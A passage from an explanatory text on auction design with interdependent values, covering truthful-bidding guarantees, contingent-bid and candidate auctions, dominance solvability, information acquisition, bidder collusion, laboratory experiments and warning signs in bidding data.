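If all four numbers are independent and uniform, Bikhchandani's auction sells the painting only 61 percent of the time and produces an average value of about 0.60. Giving the painting to a randomly chosen bidder would produce 0.75, and an efficient sale, if one were possible, would produce 0.92. But if no bidder may lose money, the random draw earns the seller nothing, while the auction earns about 0.42 on average. The auction suits a seller who wants revenue and can keep the item for later, but it's a poor choice for one who mainly wants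 the item put to use.

### Three weaker guarantees

A seller who has to sell, or who finds this too wasteful, can ask for less than ex-post truthfulness.

In 1987, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proposed posterior implementation, which requires each participant's strategy to remain best after she sees what the mechanism makes public, which may be only the bids. This is the ex-post standard if the mechanism reveals every signal and the Bayesian standard if it reveals nothing.

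*Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (2006), by the same four economists, shows that a sealed second-price auction for the painting meets this standard when the signals are uniform and the seller publishes the bids. Each bidder bids what the painting would be worth to her, on average, if the rival had made the same bid. A rival who bids 0.36, for example, has a probability of about 0.4 on average. A bidder with enjoyment of 0.2 and a probability of 0.5 then expects the painting to be worth about 0.40, so she is glad to win at 0.36. But if the rival's enjoyment is 0.36 and his probability is zero, the painting is worth only 0.2 to her, and she would regret winning if she learned his full signal. Her bid also depends on the assumed distribution, so this standard is of little use to a seller who is unsure what the bidders believe.

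**An ascending auction with two signals.** *Ascending Auctions with Multidimensional Signals* (Heumann, 2016) studies the sale of a house to bidders who know their own taste for it and have a noisy signal about its resale value. When a bidder drops out, the others cannot tell whether her taste or her resale signal made her leave. Heumann shows that if the signals are normally distributed, each bidder can combine hers into one weighted number and bid as if that number were her only signal.

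If the other bidders put a lot of weight on their resale signals, winning lowers a bidder's estimate of the resale value more, so she also puts more weight on her own signal. With enough bidders, a large common component and noisy signals about it, there are three symmetric equilibria. The total gain and the seller's profit are both high in the equilibrium where bidders act almost as if values were private, and both low in the one where they act almost as if values were common. The third lies between them. When bidders differ in both taste and resale information, publishing an appraisal can also reduce the seller's profit, whereas it helps in the standard one-signal model. A sufficiently precise public signal can bring the profit close to zero.

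**Bidders whose information hardly matters.** The third approach is to bound what a liar can gain. McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Implementation with interdependent valuations*, call a bidder informationally small if her signal barely changes the probabilities of the possible facts about the item, given what the others know. One seismic test among fifty is an example. For a single item, their auction charges the winner the second-highest computed value, the rule that earlier tempted a bidder to understate her signal. They prove that her gain from lying, when the others are truthful, is at most

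2M(n − 1)·D,

where M is the highest possible value and D adds up the changes in the probabilities that her lie would cause. Suppose ten firms bid for a tract worth at most 100, and the only question is whether it holds oil. If one firm's report can move the probability of oil by 0.1 percentage points, D is 0.002 and the gain is at most 3.6. If it can move the probability by 10 points, the bound is 360, which tells the seller nothing.

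When bidders are small enough, reporting truthfully is a best response after the fact with probability at least 1 − ε, for a small ε. The signals may have any number of parts, and the auction doesn't need single crossing, which fails whenever firms earn different amounts per barrel from the same uncertain quantity of oil.

McLean and Postlewaite make truthful reporting exactly optimal on average by adding small rewards that depend on how well a bidder's report predicts the others' reports. This works only if signals are correlated and the seller knows how they are correlated. The rewards are never negative, so they cannot make a bidder worse off, unlike the large side bets of Crémer and McLean. The total the seller pays in rewards shrinks to zero as the number of bidders grows, provided that the bidders' signals are independent once the facts about the item are known. The approach therefore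 suits a sale with many comparably informed bidders better than one with an art dealer and two amateurs, where it is unsuitable.

### Letting bids depend on the rival's value

Even if one number can carry each bidder's information, the seller may not know the functions that turn signals into values. A price clock avoids the problem by leaving the calculation to the bidders. Dasgupta and Maskin found a sealed-bid alternative in which each bidder submits a schedule showing how their own value depends on the others' values. The seller then looks for values that fit all the schedules at once.

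Take the earlier example with v_1 = 2s_1 + s_2, v_2 = s_1 + 3s_2 and signals of 0.8 and 0.3.

1. Bidder 1 does not know s_2. If bidder 2's value is x, then s_2 must be (x − 0.8)/3, which makes her own value 1.6 + (x − 0.8)/3. Her schedule is therefore 4/3 + x/3.
2. By the same reasoning, bidder 2's schedule is 0.75 + x/2.
3. The seller solves v_1 = 4/3 + v_2/3 and v_2 = 0.75 + v_1/2. The solution is 1.9 and 1.7, the true values, so bidder 1 wins.
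4. For the price, the seller finds the point where bidder 2's schedule gives back the value put into it. Solving x = 0.75 + x/2 gives 1.5.

The seller has found the efficient winner and the same threshold price as the generalized Vickrey auction without seeing a signal or a value function. Bidder 1 cannot change the price, because it depends only on bidder 2's schedule. She wins exactly when her value is above the price if she submits an honest schedule. Under the conditions for this result, each schedule has a slope below 1, so the equations have only one solution.

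With two bidders, the only point that matters on each schedule is the one where both bidders would value the item equally. The result would be the same if bidder 1 submitted a flat bid of 2 and bidder 2 a flat bid of 1.5. A bidder who knows nothing about her rival's value function can also submit a flat bid, and her position is then much the same as in an ordinary second-price auction.

Maskin's example shows that flat bids are not enough with three bidders. The values are v_1 = s_1 + ⅔s_2 + ⅓s_3, v_2 = s_2 + ⅓s_1 + ⅔s_3 and v_3 = s_3. If s_1 and s_2 are both 1, bidder 1's schedule is 7/9 + ⅔x_2 − ⅑x_3 and bidder 2's is 7/9 + ⅓x_1 + 5/9·x_3, where x_j is bidder j's value. Bidder 3 bids her signal. If she bids 0.7, the solution for the three values is 1.9, 1.8 and 0.7, so bidder 1 wins. If she bids 1.3, the other two schedules stay the same, but the solution becomes 2.1, 2.2 and 1.3, so bidder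 2 wins. The prices are again those of the generalized Vickrey auction.

The seller doesn't need to know the value functions, but the bidders do. To write these schedules, bidders 1 and 2 had to know how everyone's signals affect everyone's value. With three or more bidders, the equations can also have several solutions. In Dasgupta and Maskin's auction, the seller then publishes the schedules and the bidders choose among the solutions. If their choices don't match, the item stays unsold. Contingent bids are realistic for a few firms that know one another's business well, but those firms could usually manage a price clock too.

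### When only the bidder knows her value function

An oil company's production costs may be as secret as its seismic tests. *Private Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Goldner and Zheng, 2021) gives the first guarantees for a seller when neither the seller nor the rivals know a bidder's value function. Each bidder reports both a signal and a function, or answers questions about the function.

Single crossing no longer helps when the seller does not know the value functions. Suppose an item is worth s_1·s_2 to each of two bidders, and both signals are 1. Without a lottery, one bidder loses, say bidder 2. Suppose instead that bidder 2's signal is 0 and his value function is ½ + s_2. The item is then worth nothing to bidder 1 and ½ to bidder 2, so a seller with a finite approximation factor must sell it to bidder 2 for at most ½. In the first case, bidder 2 can therefore claim to be in the second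 and buy an item worth 1 to him for at most ½. Single crossing holds in both cases, yet no truthful rule without a lottery has a finite factor. With n bidders, a similar example shows that no truthful lottery does better than choosing the winner at random.

Bidder 2 lies by reporting a lower signal, which makes the item look worthless to his rival, and a more generous value function, which offsets the lower signal in his own computed value. To prevent such lies, a bidder's report may affect her chance of winning only through her computed value v_i(s), and that chance must not fall as the value rises. Eden, Goldner and Zheng prove that this condition is sufficient, and almost necessary, for ex-post truthfulness. The seller therefore cannot compare a bidder's value with her rivals' actual values, which depend on her signal, but only with what those values would be without her information.

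The simplest useful auction does this directly. Call values d-critical if, for any list of signals, at most d bidders could lower a given value by dropping their own signal to its minimum. If everyone's value depends on the highest signal alone, d is 1. The auction has three steps:

1. For each bidder, compute the rivals' values with her signal set to its lowest level.
2. She is a candidate if her own value is higher than all of these.
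3. Each candidate wins with probability 1/(d + 1) and, if she wins, pays the highest of the rivals' values from step 1.

Suppose three bidders value an item at 3, 2.5 and 1 times the highest signal, and their signals are 2, 5 and 4. Their values are then 15, 12.5 and 5. Removing bidder 1's signal leaves the others' values unchanged, and her value exceeds both, so she is a candidate at a price of 12.5. Without bidder 2's signal, the highest signal would be 4 and bidder 1's value would be 12, which is below bidder 2's value of 12.5, so bidder 2 is also a candidate, at a price of 12. Bidder 3 is not a candidate. A coin flip picks the winner from the two candidates, so the winner's value averages 13.75.

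The bidder with the highest value is always a candidate. Any other candidate must be able to lower that value with her own signal, so there are at most d others and the probabilities never add up to more than 1. Ties must be broken in a fixed order. The factor is d + 1, and no truthful auction can guarantee a better one for such values.

Values that are submodular over signals are harder, because every signal may matter a little. Eden, Goldner and Zheng reached an approximation factor that grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of bidders. *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a constant, 5.55, and extended the method to several identical items. *Private Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) lowered the factor to 5. It treats the chance of winning as a cake that bidders with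 higher values start eating earlier. Each bidder's share is computed separately, using rivals' values that leave out her signal, and the proof shows that the shares never add up to more than one cake. A March 2026 review of the field by Loiseau and colleagues lists no later paper on private value functions.

| What the seller can assume about values | Factor reached | Best factor possible |
|---|---|---|
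| Single crossing only | n, by random draw | n |
| Each value depends on at most k rivals' signals | 2(k + 1) | At least k + 1 |
| d-critical | d + 1 | d + 1 |
| Submodular over signals | 5 | At least 2 |

For comparison, the best factor for submodular values when the seller knows the functions is 3.315, so the known guarantees are not much worse when the functions are secret. The bidders also do not have to report their whole functions. In the 2021 auction for submodular values, the seller asks each of n bidders for her signal and her value at 2n − 1 lists of signals, which is 19 values per bidder when there are ten bidders.

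With four bidders who know little about one another, a random draw still gives the seller a better worst-case guarantee than the candidate auction, unless she has reason to think that each value depends on only one or two signals at a time. In that case, the candidate auction's guarantee is at least as good as the draw's, and the auction also raises some revenue.

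## Judging whether bidders will answer truthfully

The ex-post guarantee holds only if the other bidders are truthful, which the definition does not ensure. A seller who relies on it has to judge whether bidders will expect one another to be truthful and understand why truthfulness is then in their own interest. Bidders may also have something to gain from lying that the auction's rules do not account for.

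### A second equilibrium in the same auction

In the earlier example, two bidders have values v_i = 2s_i + s_j and signals between 0 and 1, and bidding 3s_i in a sealed second-price auction is an efficient ex-post equilibrium. Chung and Ely (2019) show in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* that the same auction has infinitely many other ex-post equilibria in which the bidder with the lower value sometimes wins.

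Their construction changes the bids only in a middle band of signals, say from 0.4 to 0.6. In that band, bidder 1 bids 1.2 + s_1, the item's value to bidder 2 if his signal were 0.6. Bidder 2 bids 0.8 + s_2, its value to bidder 1 if her signal were 0.4. Outside the band, both still bid three times their signals.

When both signals are in the band, bidder 1 bids at least 1.6 and bidder 2 at most 1.4, so bidder 1 always wins. At signals of 0.45 and 0.55, she pays 1.35 for an item worth 1.45 to her and 1.55 to bidder 2. Bidder 2 could win only by paying her bid of 1.65, which would lose him 0.10. For any two signals in the band, bidder 1 gains 2s_1 − 0.8 by winning, which is never negative, and bidder 2 would gain 2s_2 − 1.2 by outbidding her, which is never positive. If one signal is outside the band, the bidder with the higher signal wins as before, and again neither regrets their bid.

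This equilibrium does little harm. With independent uniform signals, the wrong bidder wins in 2 auctions out of 100, and the average loss in those cases is 0.07. A band covering every signal would be much worse. Bidder 1 would bid 2 + s_1 and bidder 2 would bid s_2, so bidder 1 would always win, and the average price would be 0.5 instead of 1. But a sensible bidder 2 would not bid s_2, because the item is worth at least 2s_2 to him whatever bidder 1's signal is.

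With private values, a second-price auction also has inefficient equilibria, such as one where bidder 1 bids a huge amount and everyone else bids zero. All of them involve dominated bids, so a seller can dismiss them if she trusts bidders to avoid such bids. A bid is dominated if some other bid never does worse and sometimes does better. Chung and Ely point out that this trust is not enough with interdependent values, because a narrow band uses no dominated bids.

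### Ruling out bids step by step

A seller can still rule the narrow bands out if she trusts bidders to reason about one another. Consider which signals could lead a bidder to bid 1.5:

1. The item is worth between 2s and 2s + 1 to a bidder with signal s. A bid of 1.5 therefore makes sense only for signals from 0.25 to 0.75.
2. If both bidders know this, one who wins at a price of 1.5 can conclude that her rival's signal is between 0.25 and 0.75. The item is then worth between 2s + 0.25 and 2s + 0.75 to her, so 1.5 makes sense only for signals from 0.375 to 0.625.
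3. Repeating the step leaves signals from 0.4375 to 0.5625, and each further round halves the range.

In the end, a bid of 1.5 is possible only at a signal of 0.5, and the same argument at every other price leaves only bids of 3s_i. The equilibrium with the band from 0.4 to 0.6 survives two rounds, but the third rules out its bids at signals of 0.45 and 0.55. Narrower bands survive more rounds but cause smaller efficiency losses. If the losing bid is 1.5, the loser's value can exceed the winner's by at most 0.5 after one round, 0.25 after two and 0.125 after three.

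Economists call an auction dominance solvable if this process of removing dominated bids leaves only one outcome. Chung and Ely prove that with two bidders, single crossing makes the generalized Vickrey auction dominance solvable, with the efficient equilibrium as the outcome. The order of removal does not matter, as long as each dominated bid is eventually removed. For two bidders, then, the auction is almost as safe as its private-value counterpart, provided that they can carry out a few rounds of this reasoning or learn the same bids from experience.

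Chung and Ely leave price clocks for later work, though they note that the inefficient equilibria carry over to the English auction.

### Why more bidders need weaker interdependence

With n ≥ 3 bidders, single crossing does not guarantee that the generalized Vickrey auction is dominance solvable. Suppose v_i is *a* times bidder i's own signal plus the sum of the others' signals. Truthful reporting is an efficient ex-post equilibrium whenever *a* is at least 1, but Chung and Ely prove that the auction is dominance solvable only if *a* is greater than n − 1, meaning each bidder's own signal has more weight than all the others combined.

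The reason is that rivals' misreports add up. If the highest rival report is m, a winner pays *a*·m plus the sum of the rivals' reports r_j, while the item is worth *a*·s_i plus the sum of their true signals. She therefore wants to win exactly when m is below

s_i + (1/*a*)·Σ_j (s_j − r_j),

and this is her best report. If the others are truthful, the sum is zero and she reports s_i. If each of them understates by 0.1, she should overstate by 0.1(n − 1)/*a*.

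With four bidders and *a* = 4, she should overstate by 0.075, rivals who expect that should understate by 0.056, and the errors shrink toward zero. With *a* = 2, she should overstate by 0.15, rivals who expect that should understate by 0.225, and the errors grow.

Three bidders with *a* = 2 are just over the limit, and many different reports survive. Suppose a bidder with a signal of 0.1 believes that her two rivals have signals of 0.9 but report 0.45. If she reports 0.55, she wins and pays 1.8 for an item worth 2.0 to her, so she is right to exaggerate. Now suppose a bidder with a signal of 0.9 believes that her rivals have signals of 0.1 but report 0.55. She is right to report 0.45, because winning would cost her 2.2 for an item worth 2.0 to her. If the signals are in fact 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 and the bidders hold these beliefs, the item goes to the bidder with the lowest signal, although it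 is worth 2.8 to either of the others.

Chung and Ely's negative result covers only auctions in which bidders report their signals, so it leaves open whether another format would work. Bergemann and Morris largely answer that question in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (2009). They ask when a mechanism can deliver the intended outcome whatever rational participants believe, and they require truth to be strictly better than any lie. If there are n bidders and each rival's signal counts γ times as much as one's own, they find that γ must be less than 1/(n − 1), which is Chung and Ely's condition in different notation. Above that limit, no mechanism works, whether or not it asks bidders to report their signals.

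Their argument for the limit uses three bidders who each give half weight to the others' signals. Each bidder, with signal s_i, is sure that both rivals have a signal of 1 − s_i. A bidder with a signal of 0.2 then expects the item to be worth 0.2 + ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 1, and a bidder with a signal of 0.9 expects 0.9 + ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 1. The expected value is 1 for every signal, so no auction can give bidders with different signals a reason to behave differently.

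The limit tightens quickly as bidders join. A rival's signal must count for less than half as much as one's own with three bidders, less than a quarter with five and less than a tenth with eleven. The distance between the weights and the limit also matters. In a public-good example, Bergemann and Morris show that after k rounds of reasoning a report can be off by at most (γ(n − 1))^k. With four participants, this bound after five rounds is 0.08 for a weight of 0.2 and 0.59 for a weight of 0.3.

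Exceeding the limit does not mean that bidders will lie. Truth is still an equilibrium, and a familiar one is easier to settle on than the beliefs in these examples. But the seller then depends on custom, clear instructions or past sales to make bidders expect honesty from one another. (One exception is a pure common value that the highest signal alone determines, where Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found in 1985 that the second-price auction is dominance solvable.)

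### Paying for information before the sale

The ex-post conditions take the signals as given, but in practice bidders pay for them. An auction that rewards honest reports can still lead bidders to do too much or too little research.

Bergemann and Välimäki (2002), in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, prove that with private values, a Vickrey-type mechanism gives participants the right incentives both to gather information and to report it. With common values, no mechanism can do both in general. The paper also gives conditions under which participants gather too much information, and others under which they gather too little.

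Bergemann, Shi and Välimäki (2008), in *Information Acquisition in Interdependent Value Auctions*, analyze a single-item auction in which each bidder's value is her own signal plus α times the sum of the others' signals. She can pay a fixed cost to learn her signal; otherwise she knows only its average and reports that. In the generalized Vickrey auction, a winner whose signal exceeds the highest rival signal by d earns a profit of d. But she values the item only (1 − α)d more than that rival does, because her higher signal also raises the rival's value. Her private benefit from learning her signal is therefore 1/(1 − α) times the social benefit.

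Suppose six firms have signals uniform between 0 and 1, α is ½, and some firms test before the sale:

| Firm that tests | Its own average gain | Average gain in the winner's value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Second | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Third | 0.057 | 0.029 |
| Fourth | 0.041 | 0.020 |

If a test costs 0.05, three firms test, but only the first test is worth its cost, since the other two together cost 0.10 and add only 0.07. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a planner might do better by charging an entry fee. If the tests would duplicate one another, the seller could also commission one test and publish it.

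A bidder can have too little incentive to learn her signal when it determines which of two other bidders should win. In Maskin's three-bidder example, bidder 3 loses whether her signal is 0.7 or 1.3, so she has no reason to pay to learn it, although the seller needs it to choose between the other two.

A bidder in an ex-post equilibrium has no reason to learn a rival's signal. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian, 2026) shows how much this can matter by comparing second-price auctions with first-price auctions, in which the winner pays her own bid. There are two bidders, and bidder i's value is s_i + b·s_j, where s_i is her own signal, s_j is her rival's, and b is between 0 and 1. Each can pay for a noisy report on the other's signal. In the second-price auction, bidding (1 + b)s_i without buying the report is an equilibrium, and the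 item goes to the bidder who values it most. In the first-price auction, a bidder would like to learn her rival's signal so that she can bid no more than she needs to win. Tian proves that this auction has no efficient equilibrium in which both bidders follow the same deterministic strategy.

In a second example in the same paper, the first-price auction earns more. The item is worth s_1 + s_2 to both bidders, and each can learn the other's signal for free. In the second-price auction, each can choose not to learn it and bid twice her own signal, for an average price of 2/3. In the first-price auction, both can learn the other's signal and bid the full value, for an average price of 1. Milgrom and Weber's ranking, in which the second-price auction earns at least as much, assumes that bidders' information does not depend on the format. The reversal is fragile because bidders earn nothing in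 the first-price equilibrium, so even a tiny cost of learning the rival's signal would eliminate that equilibrium.

### Bidders who act together

Two bidders can gain a lot by misreporting together, even though neither could gain alone. In the example with v_i = 2s_i + s_j, suppose the signals are 0.6 and 0.5. Bidder 1 normally pays 1.5 for an item worth 1.7. If bidder 2 agrees to bid zero, bidder 1 pays nothing, so the pair gains 1.5.

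Bidder 2 also has little reason to break such a deal. Bidder 1 can still bid her usual 1.8, so if he breaks the deal and wins, he pays 1.8 for an item worth 1.6 to him. She can bid that high and still benefit from the deal because her own bid doesn't set the price she pays, which is also why truthful bidding is safe in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, she would have to bid low to benefit, and bidder 2 could then outbid her cheaply.

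When values are interdependent, a ring in a price-clock auction can also mislead outsiders. Suppose bidders 1, 2 and 3 have signals 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the item is worth the sum of these signals to each of them. If all three are honest, bidder 3 leaves at 1.2, bidder 2 leaves at 1.4, and bidder 1 pays 1.4 for an item worth 1.5. If bidder 2 instead colludes with bidder 1 and leaves at zero, bidder 3 concludes that bidder 2's signal is zero and leaves at 0.8. The price falls by 0.6, partly because the ring has removed a competitor and partly because the remaining competitor now thinks the item is worth less.

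A reserve price limits how much a ring can gain. With a reserve of 1.2, the two-bidder ring gains at most 0.3 instead of 1.5. The seller can also attract outside bidders who have their own information, since bidders who judge the item by the ring's behavior are the easiest to mislead.

### Experiments with private values

Most laboratory evidence on truthful bidding comes from auctions with private values, where the experimenter tells each participant what the item is worth to her. A 1987 experiment by John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found that people bid more truthfully with a price clock than in a sealed second-price auction. Li's theory of obviousness set out to explain this difference. Experiments since 1987 have regularly found overbidding in the sealed auction.

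Li also tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with three pairs of mechanisms. The two mechanisms in each pair had the same correct outcome, but only one had an obviously dominant strategy. The first pair was a price clock and a sealed second-price auction. The second pair added a random markup to both to make them unfamiliar. In the third, people chose prizes in random order, either in turn or by submitting ranked lists in advance. In all three pairs, participants chose the dominant strategy significantly more often when it was obvious, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

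A price clock differs from a sealed auction in several ways at once, so this comparison cannot show which of them helps. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, repeated Li's two auctions and added three formats in between:

| Format | How people bid | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | One sealed bid | The result |
| Sealed bid, clock display | One sealed bid, used as an automatic exit price | A rising clock, but no exits |
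| Sealed bid, clock and exits | One sealed bid, used as an automatic exit price | A rising clock and the others' exits |
| Live clock without exits | Leaving in real time | A rising clock, but no exits |
| Live clock with exits | Leaving in real time | A rising clock and the others' exits |

Only the two live clock formats have an obviously dominant strategy. Each format had 66 to 72 participants, who took part in 20 paid auctions for prizes worth up to €130. They earned €24 on average. The measure was the average distance between losing bids and the bidders' values.

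After the first three rounds, merely displaying a clock accounted for about half of the improvement from the sealed auction to the full live clock. Bidding live, the step that the theory of obviousness predicts should help, accounted for 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. Seeing others leave accounted for almost 40 percent, although exits should not matter when all bidders know their own values.

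Live clocks had a clear advantage only in the first rounds, when participants in every format bid far too little. People who submitted sealed bids and then watched them play out on a clock did better in the second round than people on live clocks had done in the first. In the unfamiliar auctions with random markups, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found no advantage for live clocks even at the start, which conflicts with Li's result.

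They also fitted a model of how people decide. In a sealed auction, people seem to weigh all possible bids at once and bid too high. With a clock display, they seem to ask at each price whether to go a little further, so they stop slightly early, though they soon notice the mistake.

Other private-value experiments they review suggest that incentives and experience also matter. When experimenters changed the losses from overbidding, sealed bids changed a lot and clock bids much less. Practice in clock auctions partly carried over to later sealed auctions, and experience made up for lower cognitive ability. A clock display and a few practice rounds, perhaps against computer opponents, may give a seller most of the benefit of a live auction.

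### Experiments with interdependent values

Private-value experiments don't show whether people can work out what an item is worth from one another's behavior, because the truthful bid is a number shown on the screen. With interdependent values, a bidder has to work out what the item would be worth if she won. Li cites several laboratory studies in which participants had trouble with this kind of reasoning.

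In 2004, Oliver Kirchkamp and Benny Moldovanu tested whether a price clock makes this easier, using groups of three bidders whose values depended asymmetrically on one another's signals. In this setting, as in Maskin's three-bidder example, only the English auction has an efficient equilibrium. Consistent with this, the English auction in the experiment more reliably gave the item to the bidder with the highest value.

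Suppose three bidders sit in a circle, and each one's value is her own signal plus half the signal of the neighbor on her right. A bidder learns something directly about her own value if her right neighbor leaves the auction first, but not if her left neighbor does. She therefore has to notice who has left, not just how many remain. Better allocation in the English auction is good evidence that people use such information, but it does not show that they use it exactly as the equilibrium requires.

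In 1996, Dan Levin, John Kagel and Jean-François Richard compared English clock auctions with first-price auctions for items of common value. Inexperienced bidders paid less in the clock auctions, because seeing rivals drop out corrected the overoptimism that led them to overpay in the first-price auctions. Experienced bidders, who had largely learned to avoid the winner's curse, paid more in the clock auctions, as the theory implies. But even they did not follow the equilibrium strategy. They seemed to average their own estimate with what they inferred from earlier exits.

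An example shows how much this rule of thumb can matter. Suppose four bidders have estimates that are each off by up to 20 in either direction, with every error equally likely. Then only the highest and lowest estimates are informative, and the best guess of the value is halfway between them. If the estimates are 100, 112, 114 and 116, the best guess is 108.

In equilibrium, the first bidder leaves at 100. Each of the others then leaves halfway between 100 and her own estimate, so the next two leave at 106 and 107, and the winner pays 107. If the bidders instead average all the estimates they know, filling in their own for the rivals still in, they leave at 100, 109 and 110. The winner then pays 110, which is 2 more than the best guess of the item's value. Averaging cuts the winner's average profit from 4 to 2, but the bidders still make money, so they have little reason to stop doing it.

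In an experiment that Syngjoo Choi, José-Alberto Guerra and Jinwoo Kim reported in 2019, insiders knew their values exactly and outsiders knew only the private part of theirs. Here too, the English auction was more efficient than the sealed second-price auction.

These experiments support the price clock, with some limits. The experimenters explained the value functions to the participants, whereas bidders in a real sale have to work out for themselves how much a rival's test should matter. Participants played many rounds and usually did worst in the first ones, which is a concern for a one-off sale. They also submitted bids or dropped out of a clock auction rather than reporting signals to an auctioneer who would calculate the price, so the experiments offer no direct evidence on the generalized Vickrey auction or the signal clock.

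### Warning signs in the bidding data

A seller who has run several sales can look for departures from truthful bidding in the records. This is difficult mainly because she does not see the signals, and a high bid may come from a careless bidder or from one with a very good test result. The checks work best if she can later compare the bids with the bidders' own appraisals or with what the item turned out to be worth.

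1. **Bids outside the possible range.** With v_i = 2s_i + s_j, nobody should bid less than 2s_i or more than 2s_i + 1. Such a bid needs no theory of equilibrium to condemn it. If they are common, bidders have probably misunderstood the rules.

2. **Gaps in one bidder's bids.** In the equilibrium with the band from 0.4 to 0.6, bidder 1 never bids between 1.2 and 1.6, and bidder 2 never bids between 1.4 and 1.8. Truthful bids would fill both gaps. In that equilibrium, bidder 1 also wins every time both signals are in the band. If two evenly matched bidders meet in ten close contests and the same one wins them all, the odds against it happening by luck are 511 to 1.

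3. **Reports that are wrong on average.** If signals are unbiased estimates of something the seller can measure later, such as the oil in a tract, honest reports should be right on average. She should compare the outcome with every bidder's report on that tract. The winner's report alone will tend to be too high even if everyone is honest, as the winner's curse implies.

4. **Sealed bids that do not fall as rivals join.** Suppose an item has a common value and estimates are off by up to 20, as in the earlier example. In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder with an estimate of 110 should bid 100 against three rivals and 94 against nine. Bidders who bid the same in both cases are ignoring the winner's curse. With private values, the number of rivals should make no difference to the bids.

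5. **Exits that ignore earlier exits, or copy them.** If the item is worth the sum of three signals, a bidder with a signal of 0.5 should leave at 1 plus a third of the price at which the first bidder left. An exit price 0.3 higher for the first leaver should therefore raise the second's by 0.1. If it does not move at all, the bidders are treating their values as private. If it moves by the full 0.3, they are following one another, and one early mistake could mislead everyone.

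6. **Prices stuck near the reserve.** A ring's losing members bid far below their own appraisals or leave the clock almost immediately. Other signs are bidders who take turns winning, and winners who later resell to a losing bidder or hire one as a subcontractor. Weak demand also produces low prices, so the appraisals matter more than the price. A firm that valued a tract at 80 and left at 5 has something to explain.

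7. **Large changes over the first few sales.** In the private-value experiments, errors fell sharply after the first round, so early bids are a poor guide to how people will bid later. If errors are still large after several sales, the seller should suspect the format and not just inexperience. Before a one-off sale, practice rounds with made-up signals are the only chance to see these mistakes, and the seller can check the practice bids exactly because she chose the signals herself.
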